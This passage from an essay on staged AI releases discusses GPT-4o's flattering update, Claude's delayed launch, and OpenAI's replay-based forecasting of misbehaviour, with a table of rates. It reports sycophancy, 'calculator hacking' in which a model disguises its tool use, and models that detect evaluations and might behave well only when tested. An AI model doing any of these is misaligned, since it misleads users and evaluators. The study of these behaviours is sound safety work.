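OpenAI could reply that the India test supports its own position, because limited access exposed the problem but nothing changed. The complaint stayed on a forum for months, whereas Microsoft limited the length of conversations within about a week of Roose's complaint. Similarly, OpenAI's experts thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and withdrew it only after the public complained.

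A weakness of small tests is that their results are much easier to ignore than public embarrassment. A company can easily dismiss a few complaints as unusual, and it may have already announced a launch date by the time they arrive.

This argument is awkward for a developer to make, though, because the developer decides how carefully to read its testers' complaints. Someone at Microsoft could have searched the support forum for the chatbot's name before the launch. Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but should have known that chatbots tend to go wrong when users provoke them.

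Microsoft also seems to have acted because of publicity more than the number of users. Roose was one person with early access and a newspaper column. DALL·E 2's preview also included a journalist, from Platformer. A developer that wanted outside pressure could invite critics to a limited test and let them publish whatever they found.

A public release doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the problems it reveals, either. OpenAI's leaders received the wave of strange emails in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT became public, and the company still released the flattering update a month later.

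### GPT-4 and Claude

OpenAI spent more than six months on safety work for GPT-4, including tests by outside experts. The experts' findings on hacking were consistent with what OpenAI later saw among state-linked groups, so at least for hacking, a small group had predicted what the public release would show.

But GPT-4's testing is imperfect evidence of what a company can learn without the public. ChatGPT, which ran on a closely related model, was available to everyone during the last three and a half months of the testing. Millions of people used it, and error reports from users went into GPT-4's training.

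Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in 2026 that the company had an early version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out but decided not to release it. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting, and that "probably the world gained a few months".

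Amodei has an interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice, but if his account is right, an AI company could see how powerful these models were in 2022 without releasing a chatbot to the public. His reason for waiting was about competition, not what the company could learn from a release, so the episode is weak evidence about which faults a private test can find.

Any comparison between a public release and a private one is limited by uncertainty about what competitors would have done. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT in a private beta for a year, another company might have launched a chatbot first. The public would then have encountered many of the same faults anyway, and OpenAI would have learned about them partly from a competitor's users. But Anthropic was holding back at the time because it feared setting off a race, so the risk of another company going first may have been smaller than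 it seemed to OpenAI.

### Limited releases in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was itself giving examples of what it could learn from limited access. In July, for example, it described a long-running model whose monitored use by staff had revealed behaviour that existing tests had missed. Before restoring access, OpenAI tested its new safeguards by recreating some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards stopped considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity.

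OpenAI said that starting with limited access had let it fix the problems before expanding. Its staff were suitable testers because they used the model for the long technical tasks it was built for. They would have been less suitable for testing a free chatbot, because an engineer who has a model improve some code for two days may learn how it behaves when it gets stuck, but not how it responds to a lonely teenager.

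OpenAI has also begun to release some of a model's capabilities more widely than others. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, identifies GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The more widely released version refuses advanced cyber requests.

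A developer can set different access levels for different things a model can do. It can release a chatbot to the public to learn how people use it for writing or advice, and have a few testers find out what the model can do in cyberattacks. This leaves OpenAI with little evidence of what real criminals would do with the restricted features, but few people would want it to release them to find out.

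### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has also found a way to use one model's conversations to test the next. Its researchers wrote about tests built from production traffic in December 2025. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a fuller version, which works like this:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and removes identifying information. It uses only conversations from people who allow training on their data.
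2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. An automated system searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Other models count how often each known kind occurs, and OpenAI treats the result as a forecast.
5. After the release, OpenAI measures the same things in real conversations and compares them with the forecast.

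Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to check forecasts for several models in the GPT-5 series. For types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven.

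The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but some were much worse. The table shows a selection for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

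In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues say their method would have found it before that model's release. But the method's forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Over all 20 behaviours, the method did no better on average than assuming each would stay as common as before, although it did better on most of those that changed substantially.

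The forecast for emotional reliance is perhaps the most worrying, because OpenAI had been slow to recognise that problem. The simulation suggested that it would become slightly rarer, but it became two and a half times as common. This may be because the method tests a single reply, while attachment builds up as a person and a chatbot respond to each other. But OpenAI found no meaningful improvement when it simulated several replies in preliminary experiments, and Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live product.

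Searching for unknown problems also takes a large sample. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they wanted to be 95% sure of catching all such kinds if there were up to ten. For misbehaviour that occurs at rate p, this takes about 20/p replies instead of 3/p. With about 700,000 replies, they could expect to find anything that occurred more than about once in 35,000. According to OpenAI, the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so it would probably miss a disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations.

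A simulation like this might well have caught the flattery of April 2025 without anyone outside OpenAI having to use the new version. Flattery shows up in single replies, and OpenAI already had plenty of conversations to replay. OpenAI would have needed to set up a grading model to check for sycophancy, but even an open-ended audit might have revealed that the chatbot praised almost everything.

Real conversations have another advantage now that models can often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from an evaluation, it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as evaluations, but only about 5% of both real and replayed conversations. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a traditional one and still misbehave after release. This is a better argument for testing with real conversations than OpenAI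 had in 2022, but a developer can replay them without releasing the new model to anyone.

### Where the first conversations come from

OpenAI can fairly point out that it could replay ChatGPT's traffic in 2026 only because hundreds of millions of people had been using ChatGPT. Before the first release in 2022, it had the text that API customers sent to GPT-3 and a few months of chats with beta testers. The API text was a poor substitute because people wrote differently to a chatbot.

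This shows that OpenAI needed users earlier, but not that it needed the general public. If 5,000 beta testers had each held ten conversations a week for six months, they would have produced 1.3 million conversations, as many as Williams and colleagues analysed. Some would have been repetitive, and the testers would have been less varied than the public, but OpenAI could have recruited people of different ages and occupations.

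Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, the public collection of volunteers' conversations. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three GPT-5 models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent traffic. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so some of the extra error may come from the age of the data and not from the kind of person who volunteers. Most forecasts were still within about a factor of three of the real rate.

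Past conversations are least useful when a new model can do something that earlier ones couldn't. People rarely ask a chatbot to run a two-day project if they know it will stop after ten minutes, so old conversations will contain few such requests. OpenAI had the same problem with InstructGPT, because customers began to write proper instructions only once they had a model that could follow them. In both cases, OpenAI had to let some people use the new model before it could collect realistic requests. Customers on the Playground were enough for InstructGPT, and OpenAI's own staff were enough for the long-running model of 2026.
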